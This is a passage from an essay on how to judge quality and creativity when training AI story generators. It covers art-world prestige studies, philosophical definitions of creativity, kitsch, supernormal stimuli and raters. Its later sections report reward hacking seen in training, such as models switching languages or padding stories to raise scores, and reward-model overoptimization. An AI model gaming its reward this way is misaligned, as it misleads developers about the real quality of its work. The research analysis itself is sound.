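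*Quantifying reputation and success in art* (Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues, 2018) studied gatekeepers on a much larger scale, using the exhibition histories of 496,354 artists between 1980 and 2016. It connected two galleries or museums whenever an artist showed at one and then at the other, and counted an institution as prestigious if it had strong connections to other prestigious institutions. This measure ignored prices, but it agreed closely with the value of the art each institution showed.

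They then followed 31,794 artists who were born between 1950 and 1990 and had at least ten exhibitions. Of those whose first five exhibitions were, on average, at institutions in the top 20% for prestige, 58.6% were still at that level in their last five, and 0.2% had fallen to the bottom 40%. Of those who started in the bottom 40%, 10.2% (240 artists) reached the top 20%. In a larger group, 39% of artists with a high-prestige start were still exhibiting ten years after their fifth exhibition, compared with 14% of those with a low-prestige start.

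A simulation in which each artist's next venue depended only on the current one failed to reproduce these careers, because all the artists drifted towards galleries of middling prestige. When Fraiberger and colleagues made the next venue also depend on the prestige of the artist's recent exhibitions, artists who succeeded early stayed near the top, as in real life.

These results would look much the same whether good galleries spotted talent early or an early show made an artist's career regardless of talent. ArtsJournal's *identification please* (2018) makes this objection and adds that more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Prestige, prices and survival all measure how the art world treated an artist, and nobody in the study judged the art.

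Fraiberger and colleagues have one piece of evidence that talent isn't the whole explanation. They assume that talent is unrelated to an artist's country of birth, but artists from some countries were much more likely to start at prestigious institutions. The assumption is reasonable for talent at birth but less safe for skill at thirty, because art schools differ between countries. Still, the most likely explanation is that galleries miss many good artists who live far from them, much as the canon seems to miss many good works.

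The study also proposes that prestigious venues choose some artists by lottery to make access fairer. A lottery would supply the kind of data ArtsJournal asks for. If the winners did as well as artists the curators picked, the venue would probably explain most of their success.

### What credentials may bring with them

A reward model trained on book deals and prizes learns to predict gatekeepers' decisions. Spangher and colleagues define a creative domain as one in which the field, meaning people such as editors, juries and voters, decides what a product is worth. This definition is useful for collecting data, but it does not distinguish deciding which story wins a prize from deciding which one is good. Their correction for irrelevant features could also miss a class preference for restrained prose, because restraint is a feature of the text that critics have long called a merit.

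Hiring raters with degrees in writing raises the same problem. In the example of the dead father's house, 75 of 100 experienced readers chose the plain story. Some may have chosen it for the mugs. Others may have learned to find ornament vulgar, and Hume's advice to set prejudice aside is hard to follow when you don't know you have the prejudice. A few may have given the answer they thought an educated person should give, as some of Bourdieu's manual workers did when they called a photograph beautiful but added that they would never think of taking one like it. These votes all look the same in a reward model's training data, so the model may learn to reward plainness itself. The generator could then earn high scores with short sentences about household objects that have no bearing on the story.

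The developer could test for this by commissioning two ornate and two plain versions of the story. In only one version of each style would the mugs turn out to matter on the last page. If credentialed raters preferred the plain version in which the mugs never matter to the ornate one in which they do, style would be influencing their choices more than structure. The developer could also compare raters who had the same training but grew up in different classes. If they made the same choices, family background would seem to have little effect after training, although the training might itself have taught them the taste of one class.

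## Novelty, surprise and value in definitions of creativity

A story generator rewarded for short sentences about household objects will tend to write much the same story every time. A developer could discourage this by also rewarding novelty, which a program can estimate by measuring how much each story differs from others. This would still involve judgments of taste, because most definitions of creativity require a work to be good as well as new, and even novelty is hard to measure without first deciding which differences matter.

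### Two conditions or three

Psychologists mostly use what Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger (2012) called "the standard definition", under which a creative product is both original and effective, meaning useful, worthwhile or suited to its task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for requiring effectiveness: a meaningless string of letters can be new, but nobody would compliment its author on it.

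The philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third condition, surprise. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), she calls people creative if they can produce things, from jokes to scientific theories, that are "new, surprising, and valuable".

"New" can mean new to the person who has the idea or new to everyone. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls her idea psychologically creative because it is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first, and keeps "historically creative" for ideas that, as far as we know, nobody has had before. Livingston's *Explicating 'creativity'* gives a similar example from the high jump. Richard Fosbury invented a way of going over the bar backwards and won an Olympic gold medal with it in 1968. Debbie Brill independently worked out a similar jump about two years after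 he did. Both were creative, though only Fosbury was first. Valeriy Brumel had jumped higher than anyone before him, but he used the familiar technique, so he set a record without being creative.

It is harder to say what is new to a language model, because a large model's training data almost certainly include *Macbeth*. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that much of models' apparent creativity comes from the human writing they learned from. A reader's enjoyment may depend only on whether the idea is new to that reader.

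Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative, each with its own kind of surprise:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr compared an atom to the solar system. The surprise is like that of a 100-to-1 outsider winning a race.
- Exploratory creativity finds a new possibility within an existing style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", and English grammar had always allowed that many adjectives. The surprise is that the style had room for it.
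- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style. Arnold Schoenberg gave up the convention that music returns at the end to its home key, and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom. The result seems impossible until somebody produces it.

The line between exploratory and transformational creativity depends on how we describe the rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo as exploratory, and says that plot twists can involve transformational creativity. But mystery readers expect a twist, so a writer who supplies one may only be following the genre's rules. Even Schoenberg's music counts as rule-following if we describe the rule as arranging the twelve notes of the chromatic scale.

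### Multiplying the parts

Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, turns nearly the same three conditions into a formula. American patent law requires an invention to be new, useful and nonobvious, so Simonton scores an idea's novelty (N), utility (U) and surprise (S) from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

C = N × U × S

Anyone who invented the wheel today would get zero for novelty, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would get zero for utility, so neither would be creative. If we added the scores instead, Simonton argues, both would count as extremely creative. Suppose somebody scores three pieces of writing like this:

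| | N | U | S | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string of letters | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| A polished cliché | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| The two mugs and the stranger at the door | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 2.00 |

Multiplied, the random string and the cliché both come out near zero. Added, the random string narrowly beats the mugs.

But multiplying the scores doesn't reduce disagreements about quality. A lover of ornament who gives the mugs 0.2 for utility instead of 0.8 will find them a quarter as creative. An admirer of Dada poetry who gives the random string 0.5 will rank it above the mugs. The formula excludes nonsense only because nearly everyone agrees that it is worthless.

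### What each score depends on

Almost anything is the first of some kind, so somebody has to decide which kinds matter. Livingston's example is Erich Segal's *Love Story*, a hackneyed novel that was also the first bestselling romance by a classics professor at Yale.

A program's novelty score for a story depends on which other texts it compares the story with. Suppose the score is the share of the other stories in a batch that are clearly different from it. In a batch of one plain story and nine similar ornate ones, the plain story scores 1 and each ornate story scores 1/9. If the same plain story is instead in a batch with eight similar plain stories and one ornate one, it scores 1/9 and the ornate story scores 1.

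Ismayilzada and colleagues measure novelty by calculating how far apart in meaning a text's words are and comparing the result with that for a set of other responses to the prompt. A larger difference in either direction gives a higher novelty score, so a dull paragraph that stays on one subject could score as highly as one that ranges unusually widely.

Surprise depends on the observer. Simonton describes two men in 1870s California who independently invented the same water wheel. Hesse didn't apply for a patent because he thought the wheel was an obvious extension of an earlier device. Pelton, who had begun from a different starting point, got the idea from a lucky accident with splashing water. The wheel therefore surprised Pelton but not Hesse.

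In automatic measures, the observer is usually a language model. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to it based on the preceding words. In *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration*, Sahu and Vechtomova used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got an average of 10.12 for "a knowledge of the world" and 11.21 for "a just dream with the fire", so a typical word in the second line was a little less than half as probable. They take this as a sign of greater potential for novelty, but some of the difference may come from the awkward grammar. Word-by-word scores can also miss surprises in the plot. For example, a story can say in ordinary words that a stranger reached for the light switch and still surprise the reader with what this implies about the dead father.

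People don't necessarily like a line with high surprisal. Sahu and Vechtomova fit their model to each person's preferences, because a line can inspire one person and leave another unmoved even though its measurements are the same for both.

Value is the hardest of the three to measure. Ismayilzada and colleagues use a reward model's score, which still depends on the preferences of the people whose votes trained the model. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for stories that matched human judgments of creativity 68% of the time. General-purpose models seem to do worse as judges. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), the highest correlation between such a model's scores and those of human evaluators was 0.234. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) reports that models apply different standards and so judge different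 ideas creative. A developer who chooses a model as judge therefore also chooses a standard, whereas the consensual assessment technique leaves that choice to the human judges.

Simonton also explains why a better measure of novelty can't replace the judgment of value. If the maker of an idea knew in advance that it would work, the idea wouldn't be surprising. A surprising good idea and a surprising bad one therefore look alike until somebody tests them. An engineer can test an aeroplane by trying to fly it, but the only way to test a story is to have someone read and judge it.

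### Whether creativity requires value

Some philosophers think value doesn't belong in the definition of creativity. Their usual example is a torturer who keeps inventing new ways to cause pain and seems creative, though nothing good comes of it.

Defenders of the value condition point out that "creative" is a term of praise, like "progress", and that a change for the worse isn't progress. David Novitz even denies that destructive acts can be creative. This seems to save the definition by stipulation, because most people understand the phrase "evil creativity". Berys Gaut's answer is better. He says that a creative thing has to be good of its kind, so a new torture device can be creative if it is good as a torture device. Livingston similarly requires only that a creative act be an effective means to its end, whether or not the end is good.

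Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reject these weaker conditions too. They imagine a torturer whose elaborate new device kills the victim too quickly. It is bad even as a torture device, but they think the torturer was still creative in devising it. They also mention Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, which contained a contradiction, and Arseny Avraamov's symphony of factory sirens, which seems to have been a dead end. Frege's failure inspired Bertrand Russell, but Hills and Bird say Frege would have been just as creative if he had never published the work.

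They replace value with imagination. On their view, creative people use their imagination to produce many new ideas and are motivated to complete them. This also lets them answer the argument from what Kant called "original nonsense". The argument shows that newness isn't enough for creativity, but not that value is the missing part. Typing random letters takes no imagination, so a lack of imagination could explain why the result isn't creative just as well as a lack of value could.

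Hills and Bird's argument about the astronomer William Herschel is less convincing. Herschel discovered Uranus, but he also believed that the Sun was cool and inhabited. They say that the same powerful imagination produced both ideas, so it would be wrong to call him creative only when he was right. But creativity could be a disposition to produce valuable things that sometimes fails, just as an archer who misses is still using a skill for hitting targets.

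Part of the dispute is about what the word "creative" applies to. Hills and Bird define creativity as a trait of persons, while Gaut's condition concerns the things people make. *The value of creativity* recommends distinguishing creative processes from creative products, though it holds that value is part of both. With that distinction, we could say that the torturer went through a creative process but produced a device that wasn't creative.

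A developer needs a standard of quality whether or not creativity includes value. If it does, scoring a story's creativity involves judging how good the story is. If it doesn't, a highly creative story may be worthless, so the developer needs a second score for value. In their later paper *Against creativity*, Hills and Bird argue that being more creative is often in tension with producing something of value.

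Gaut and several others also require a creative thing to come from an agent, so they don't call a beautiful snowflake creative. They could deny that a model's story is creative for the same reason, but that wouldn't settle whether the story is good.

### Proofs and stories

In mathematics, part of a result's value, its correctness, does not depend on taste. A computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, regardless of whether a person or an AI system found it and how beautiful or ugly people think it is.

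But a correct result isn't necessarily valuable. A program could multiply pairs of integers forever without making a mistake or doing anything creative. Somebody has to judge which theorems matter. With a famous open problem, mathematicians made that judgment before anyone had a proof, so once a proof arrives, they mostly need to check it. Fiction has no list of unwritten stories that readers already agree would be valuable.

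Boden described the same contrast in older programs that improved their designs by making random changes and keeping the best results. For a program that located leaks in oil pipelines, people could state what counted as a good result, and the program selected the results itself. For programs that made pictures, a person had to choose the best ones in each generation. She thought producing the changes was relatively easy and the difficulty was stating our aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them. Reward models can now choose without such a statement, but only by imitating choices people have already made.

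### Works that change the standard

This is a particular problem for transformational work. Suppose a listener in 1910 gives a piece by Schoenberg 0.95 for novelty, 0.95 for surprise and only 0.1 for value, because it never settles into a key. Its creativity score, the product of the three, is 0.09. If later listeners learn to hear what holds the piece together and raise its value to 0.8, the score rises to 0.72, even if we keep the 1910 scores for novelty and surprise.

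The first listener would probably also have given 0.09 to a piece that broke the same rule and had nothing else to offer, so the score can't be used to distinguish a work that will change the standard from one that merely fails to meet it. Most works that break the rules probably fail. Raters who mark them down will therefore usually be right, and a developer has little reason to notice the exceptions.

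This is less of a problem in mathematics. Lobachevsky changed the rules of geometry, but other mathematicians could still check whether his theorems followed from his axioms. Seeing that the new geometry was worth studying still took judgment.

A reward model is likely to be more conservative than its raters, because they can change their minds and its training votes may all predate the new style. To test whether raters were missing something, a developer could have them read ten stories in the new style before scoring an eleventh. Familiarity alone might raise the score, so a second group should read ten stories that break the old rules at random and then score another of that kind. If only the first group's scores rose, the new style would probably have merits that the old standard had missed.

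### Rewarding quality and variety together

Several recent training methods reward a model for producing responses that differ from one another as well as being good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Darling. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, a reward model scores their quality, and a second model groups those that say essentially the same thing. Each response's diversity is the share of the others that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

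Suppose a batch has four stories: three nearly identical ornate ones, each with a quality of 0.8, and a plain one with 0.6. If the reward is quality alone, the plain story scores below the batch average, so training makes it less likely. Under Darling, the plain story keeps its 0.6, but each ornate story drops to 0.27 because it differs from only one of the other three. Training now makes the plain story more likely. A weak joke with a quality of 0.3 in its place would also become more likely, but a random string with a quality of 0.01 would not.

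Li and colleagues also dropped a scaling step, in which the usual algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores in its batch. Their tests on a small Llama model from Meta show the effect of each change. GPT-4o judged the responses to creative-writing prompts, and a separate test counted how many distinct answers the model gave to the same prompt:

| Training | Win rate on creative writing | Distinct answers |
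|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, no scaling step | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity, no scaling step (Darling) | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the model's variety, and Darling restored it. It is less clear that rewarding diversity improved the writing. The diversity reward raised the win rate by 8.6 points when Li and colleagues kept the scaling step, but by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error, when they dropped it. The diversity measure also compares each response only with others in the same batch, so eight different clichés would get the maximum score.

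Multiplying the two scores, as Simonton argued for, made little difference here. When Li and colleagues added them instead, the win rate was 69.2%. This may be because a trained model rarely writes the sort of nonsense that addition would reward.

A cruder reward than Darling's favored four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other responses. In mathematics, the model learned to earn it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its average accuracy on the first try fell from 23.4% to 22.5%, while Darling raised it to 26.9%. On creative-writing prompts, the cruder reward produced a win rate of 71.9%, slightly above Darling's. Perhaps it does no harm in fiction, but GPT-4o might also rate padded stories higher, and stories have no answer key that would reveal this.

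Ismayilzada and colleagues train models on pairs of human responses, one of which people rated as more creative. They add the preferred response's scores for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, and the model learns more from responses with higher totals. Adding is less risky here, because a random string's scores would count only if people had rated it the more creative of a pair. In human and automatic evaluations, their models produced more novel and surprising responses than GPT-4o while keeping quality high.

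More recently, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, taught models when to write more like their less predictable earlier versions, from before developers trained them to follow instructions. People rated the resulting stories as more creative than the ordinary models' stories in 70.3% of comparisons. But GPT-5 mini scored the stories as less relevant for all five models tested, with one model's average falling from 4.91 to 4.31 out of 5. In the same tests, a model trained with Ismayilzada and colleagues' method scored 3.09 for relevance, compared with 3.99 for the ordinary version. Readers may have liked the *CreativeInstruct* stories even though they strayed from the prompt, or they may have taken the straying as a sign of creativity. If Hills and Bird are right, a reader can call a story more creative without thinking it better.

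## Kitsch, exaggerated stimuli and optimizing for approval

Readers can also enjoy a story more while thinking less of it. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people compared stories by language models with stories by human writers and chose the model's story as more enjoyable 67% of the time. They also said which story in each pair was kitschier. The participants fell into four groups by how they defined kitsch, and the link between kitschiness and enjoyment depended on the definition. In one group, people enjoyed the model's story more 80% of the time when they judged it kitschier, but only 52% of the time when they judged the human story kitschier. This is odd, because "kitsch" is usually an insult. In another group, people were less likely to enjoy the model's story more when they judged it kitschier.

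### Kittens and washing machines

The word "kitsch" appeared in southern Germany in the late nineteenth century, and its origin is uncertain. According to the introduction to a 2024 special issue of the journal ESPES, it may come from Munich artists who mispronounced the English word "sketch" while selling quick landscapes to tourists, or from the name of a tool for scraping mud and excrement off streets. Most early writers on kitsch condemned it, and one called it "the most murderous drug in the world".

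Greenberg (1939), in *Avant-Garde and Kitsch*, applied the word "kitsch" to most commercial culture, including magazine covers, tap dancing and Hollywood films. He thought kitsch copies the effects of art but leaves out whatever produced them. In his example, a Russian peasant prefers a battle scene by the painter Ilya Repin to a Picasso. A viewer has to reflect on the Picasso before feeling much, but Repin has already put the feeling into the picture. Greenberg later rejected this definition, which is far too broad if it covers tap dancing, but the idea of a ready-made effect is still useful.

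In *Kitsch and Art*, the philosopher Tomas Kulka defines kitsch more narrowly, as depicting something emotionally charged and instantly identifiable without substantially enriching what we associate with it. In a passage reproduced in *Kitsch and Its Object (T. Kulka) I* (2012), he imagines advising a painter who needs to produce kitsch but doesn't know how. He recommends a fluffy kitten or a child in tears, and says it would take some ingenuity to paint the kitten without producing kitsch. A chair or a washing machine won't do, however badly it is painted, because viewers have no ready feelings about it.

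The two mugs in the plain story are like the washing machine. Few readers feel anything about a mug, so the feeling has to come from the story. Suppose the writer adds an old dog that still waits at the door for the dead man. Some readers will cry on the first page, but they would cry about any such dog, and they learn nothing about this father from it. Kulka would probably call the dog kitsch. If the dog ran to greet the stranger on the last page, readers would learn something from it, and it would be harder to call it kitsch.

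The honeyed silence in the ornate story fits Greenberg's definition better than Kulka's, because silence isn't an emotionally charged subject the way a kitten is. The phrase has the effect of literary writing, but the writer didn't need to notice anything about the hallway to produce it. Images like this are common in AI prose. One model wrote of laughter that escaped from a broken jar and pooled on the floorboards like amber. Readers who collect such phrases keep finding the same few dozen images, such as shadows, echoes and heartbeats, in stories by different models. The phrases often join something abstract to something tangible.

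A reader can check how much an image contributes by swapping it for another. If the silence gathered like smoke, the writer wouldn't have to change another line, but if the woman wrapped one mug instead of two, the ending would fail. The test is imperfect, since a poet could change many good images without damaging the rest of a poem, but it separates an image that other parts of a story depend on from one that could appear anywhere.

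### The work, the reader or the critic

Kulka treats kitsch as a failure of the work. Lisa Schmalzried defines kitschiness as a disposition to provoke emotion-based enjoyment in a broad audience by using typical kitsch features. On this definition, kitschiness is response-dependent and isn't obviously a failure. Schmalzried reserves the noun "kitsch" for things that people make primarily for such enjoyment, so a good novel can have a kitschy chapter without being kitsch.

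According to Confluence's *The Problem of Kitsch*, the philosopher Robert Solomon thought that critics of kitsch were at fault. He accepted that kitsch manipulates emotions, but said this only means evoking them intentionally, which people do to one another all the time and hope art will do to them. He suspected that critics really despise tender feelings, and that this contempt has long helped upper classes look down on lower ones and men look down on women. *The Problem of Kitsch* replies that critics object to the profit motive, not the tenderness. This reply is weak, since Dickens also wrote for money.

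Furtak makes a better argument in *In Defense of Sentimentality*, a review of Solomon's book of that name. Solomon claims that nothing is wrong with sentimentality, but he also says that emotions can go wrong. It would be strange, for example, to grieve more for a goldfish than for a close friend. Someone who criticizes a sentimental response may be saying that it has gone wrong in this way, without any prejudice against emotion. Kitsch needn't be tender, either, since patriotic kitsch can stir up hatred of an enemy.

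The philosopher Nada Gatalo argues that every sentimental work is aesthetically flawed to some extent, because it offers the opposite of moral clarification. This follows only if moral clarification is an aesthetic virtue. It may be one in a novel about a family, but a lullaby can be good without it.

Whether readers are making a mistake depends on what they think they are enjoying. Thomas Küpper, also writing in ESPES, describes a "kitsch contract" under which an audience temporarily lets a work steer its feelings while keeping a sense of control. Readers who cry over the dog in this spirit haven't been fooled, though they probably have been if they conclude that the story has unusual insight into grief.

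Class contempt explains some uses of the word "kitsch", but not all. Solomon's example is a painting by William-Adolphe Bouguereau of two pretty, well-dressed little girls, and Bouguereau's customers were rich. Critics who want to check their motives could ask whether they would object to the same dog in a prizewinning novel.

### A stick with three red stripes

Research on gulls offers one explanation of why some subjects and devices work so reliably. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red patch on the parent's beak. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they peck just as vigorously at a beak with no bird attached. A long, thin stick with three red stripes at the end gets even more pecks, though it looks nothing like a beak to a person. The chicks seem to follow a rule such as "the more red edges, the better", which gets them food from real gulls but not from the stick. Biologists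 call the stick a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the original.

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen decided that he had shown the red model too often, and he adjusted his figures without repeating the experiment. When ten Cate and colleagues ran it both with the red model shown more often and with all the models shown equally often, red came first only in the second case, so Tinbergen's guess was correct, though he should have tested it.

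An exaggerated stimulus doesn't always produce a stronger response. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. The calls didn't increase feeding, and the males brought less food.

Ramachandran and Hirstein applied these ideas to art in *The Science of Art* (1999), beginning with an effect called peak shift. A rat rewarded for choosing a 3:2 rectangle over a square will later respond even more strongly to a 4:1 rectangle. A cartoonist drawing Richard Nixon does something similar by exaggerating the ways his face differs from the average. They say that "all art is caricature", though they admit that this isn't literally true. On their account, an Indian bronze of the goddess Parvati exaggerates a feminine figure, and François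 Boucher's nudes exaggerate the pink of healthy skin. They write that if gulls had an art gallery, the striped stick would qualify as a great work.

Mangan's counterexamples in *It Don't Mean a Thing If It Ain't Got That Swing* are Vermeer's paintings, which are great without being distorted, and fun-house mirrors, which distort everything without producing art. In *Concerning 'The Science of Art'* (2000), the art historian Ernst Gombrich attacks a different premise, Ramachandran and Hirstein's claim that the purpose of art can't be merely to represent reality because a camera does that easily. Gombrich replies that nobody could photograph Hell or the creation of the world. In *Art and Neuroscience*, the philosopher John Hyman complains that Ramachandran says brain imaging could test the theory but doesn't describe the experiments or their expected results.

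Ramachandran reports in *The Neurology of Aesthetics* that Doris Tsao's experiments have since confirmed one prediction, that cells in a monkey's brain that respond to a particular face respond more strongly to a caricature of it. This supports the claim about brains, but a bad caricature might excite the same cells as a good one.

Ramachandran and Hirstein concede that their laws can't distinguish the tacky pictures in business lobbies from genuine art. The same problem arises in the gull gallery, where the chicks' pecking would show that the stick excited them but not whether it was a masterpiece or kitsch.

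### Ten ornaments a page

A reward model can go wrong in the same way as the chick, by learning a rule from a narrow range of examples and applying it far outside that range. Suppose raters read pages with 0, 1 or 2 ornaments, meaning images like the honeyed silence. Their approval of a page with x ornaments is

4x − x²

This rises from 0 to 3 to 4 over the pages they see. A developer fits a straight line to those three values and gets 2x + ⅓. The fit looks good, but the line and the raters soon part:

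| Ornaments per page | Raters' approval | The line's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | −60 | 20.3 |

If a page has room for ten ornaments, a generator trained on the line's scores will use all ten, because the line keeps rising. The raters would hate the result. Another million votes on pages with 0 to 2 ornaments wouldn't help, since the best-fitting line would be the same. The developer needs votes on more heavily ornamented pages, or a model that can fit a curve. A curve of the right shape would peak at two ornaments.

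Researchers call this overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a fixed "gold" model stand in for human raters and training a second reward model on the gold model's choices. As optimization against the second model's scores went further, the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring output from a batch, the gold score followed the formula

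αd − βd²

Here α and β are constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's usual outputs. Setting α = 4 and β = 1 gives the ornament curve.

Reward models for stories make similar errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds written penalties during training as new faults appear. By step 10, the stories' characters were exchanging dramatic lines that contradicted each other or meant nothing. By step 15, the method needed a penalty for stray foreign-language characters and malformed words, which surely no rater wanted. By step 25, stories were running well past 2,000 words, with appended epilogues.

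Better prediction can fix this kind of failure, and prediction has plenty of room to improve. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched for length and free of errors, so that neither length nor errors could reveal which text people preferred. The usual type of reward model chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first were right 81.8% of the time.

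### When the raters approve

Now suppose the raters really do like every extra ornament, so their approval at first reading is 2x all the way to x = 10. A perfect reward model gives the crowded page a score of 20, the generator writes it, and the raters prefer it to anything they have read before. More votes and a more flexible model would lead to the same page, because the prediction is already correct, so any problem with the page must have another cause.

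The raters would then be in the chick's position. In stories by people, a striking image is often a sign that the writer looked hard at something, so readers have good reason to enjoy such images. A generator can produce the same kind of image without having looked at anything. But we can say the chick is making a mistake because pecking is for getting food. To say the same of the raters, we have to explain what their enjoyment is supposed to lead to.

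The audience account offers no such explanation. By its standard, the page with ten ornaments is the best these raters have read. The gold-model experiment can't detect this kind of failure either, because it uses the gold score as the truth. The page can be bad only on an account that allows a whole audience to be wrong. On the ideal-judge account, it is bad if qualified judges would dislike it, and on the property account, it is bad if the ornaments damage its unity.

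Some real results look like this second failure. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers slightly preferred the AI excerpts, while trained writers preferred the human ones. The 80% figure in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* is also suggestive, but it comes from only one of the four groups. People in that group may have used "kitschy" to mean little more than "emotional", and it would be unsurprising if they enjoyed emotional stories.

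It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that a model trained to write very long texts kept opening with phrases like "Early morning" because its reward model reliably scored them well. It also reports that the reward model gave slightly higher scores to sophisticated-sounding words. The reward model may have wrongly predicted what its raters would like, or the raters may have liked those openings. A developer could find out by showing the new texts to fresh raters from the same group. If the raters dislike the texts, the prediction was wrong.

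### First and later approval

A defender of the audience account can still appeal to what the same audience thinks later. Suppose that after the raters read twenty stories in this style, their approval of a story with x ornaments changes from 2x to 4x − x². They preferred ten ornaments at first and now prefer two. The crowded page then fails for subscribers, although it still succeeds for someone who reads only one story.

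Pairwise votes are a poor way to detect such a change. A rater comparing two stories may enjoy the honeyed silence in one, and so may the next thousand raters. But a subscriber reads about a silence like honey, amber or smoke every evening. Each story might be fine on its own, but the repetition would be a fault.

Approval may fall with repetition, but this is less certain than critics of AI prose assume. Students' ratings of Kinkade's paintings fell with repeated viewing, though most of the pictures they saw were his. In a small parallel, ten Cate and colleagues found that the gull chicks' interest in the red-patched model fell disproportionately when they saw it more often. But Mangan cites the psychologist D. E. Berlyne's finding that people and animals like moderate departures from what they are used to and dislike extreme ones. If so, readers who get used to two ornaments a page might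 start to want four.

Evidence about longer reading is scarcer. The sixty readers in Chung and colleagues' study, for example, compared passages of about 150 words, which is too short for a mannerism to become tiresome. A developer could test for this by giving some readers a single page and others a whole novel in the same style, then asking both groups about the last page.

Reflection changes what readers attend to. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), people rated stories for creativity, first intuitively and then after reflection. Emotional resonance fell from 31% of the weight in their first judgments to 22% in their later ones, while technical value rose to 37% and novelty to 27%. This seems to support the critics of kitsch. But fresh vocabulary accounted for 17.6% of the weight in the later judgments, so thinking longer might even help an ornate story.

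These figures are also about creativity. Enjoyment depended most on empathy (20.8%) and then on plot (13.9%), while fresh vocabulary contributed only 4.5%. A reader could decide on reflection that a story about a faithful dog isn't creative and still enjoy it just as much.

### Real pleasures

If the raters still love ten ornaments a page after a year of reading, a defender of popular taste can say that nothing has failed. Ortlieb and Carbon (2018) describe kitsch as offering an immediate emotional response that leaves us with what we already know, while art requires more elaborate thought. They trace the low opinion of effortless pleasure to eighteenth-century rationalism, and argue that theories of aesthetic liking still favour style over emotionally rich content. People who are ill or lonely may have good reason to want a story with no surprises. It is also unfair to fault kitsch for letting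 people have feelings without living through what usually causes them, because nearly all fiction lets people feel grief without losing anyone.

This defence is right that the pleasure is real. A toddler who loves a song about a train isn't mistaken about enjoying it, and a developer should have a reason for giving readers less of what they enjoy. But most critics of kitsch never denied that it pleases people. Kulka accepts its mass appeal but denies that the appeal is aesthetic. A dog at the door would move readers in any story, so their tears are poor evidence that this story is well written.

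The votes also don't measure what raters would think of stories they never saw. A generator that gets its highest scores with ten ornaments a page will soon stop writing plain stories, and raters can't prefer an ending with two mugs if they never see one. To learn whether they would prefer it, the developer has to keep some plain stories in the comparison, including ones with low scores, and let people read them to the end.

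## What each account implies for choosing and weighing raters

Keeping plain stories in the comparison helps only if the developer asks the right people to compare them, and the three accounts of quality differ on who those people are. The table shows how to collect judgments of stories under each account.

| | Ideal-judge account | Audience account | Property account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | Experienced readers with varied backgrounds | A random sample of the eventual readers | Careful readers who can apply the criteria |
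| How to qualify them | Test their attention, breadth of reading and fairness | Check only that they belong to the audience and answer honestly | Have them practise on passages whose features the developer knows |
| What to ask | Which story is better? | Which would you rather go on reading? | Does the story have this feature, and where? |
| Conditions | Two unhurried readings, with the author hidden | However the audience normally reads | As much time as they need, with the text in front of them |
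| How to pool the answers | Look for agreement, and treat a lasting split as a tie | Weight each group by its share of the audience | Settle each feature separately, then apply stated weights |
| What counts as an error | Missing something, or judging from prejudice or fatigue | Reporting a preference one doesn't have | Reporting a feature that isn't there, or missing one that is |

On the audience account, a developer can easily be too strict about raters' qualifications. If most of an app's users skim, a panel that excludes skimmers will read more carefully than the audience and predict its reactions less well. Sampling matters more than qualifications. Suppose commuters make up 70% of the users but only 40% of the raters, and that 80% of commuters and 25% of everyone else choose the ornate story about the dead father's house. That story loses with 47% of the votes in a simple count, but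 wins with 63.5% if each group is weighted by its share of the users.

The wording of the question can also change what raters value. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, had 117 people rate four language models' answers to everyday requests and then choose a model. People told to choose for beauty favoured concise answers, while those choosing for personal use cared more about originality and prose.

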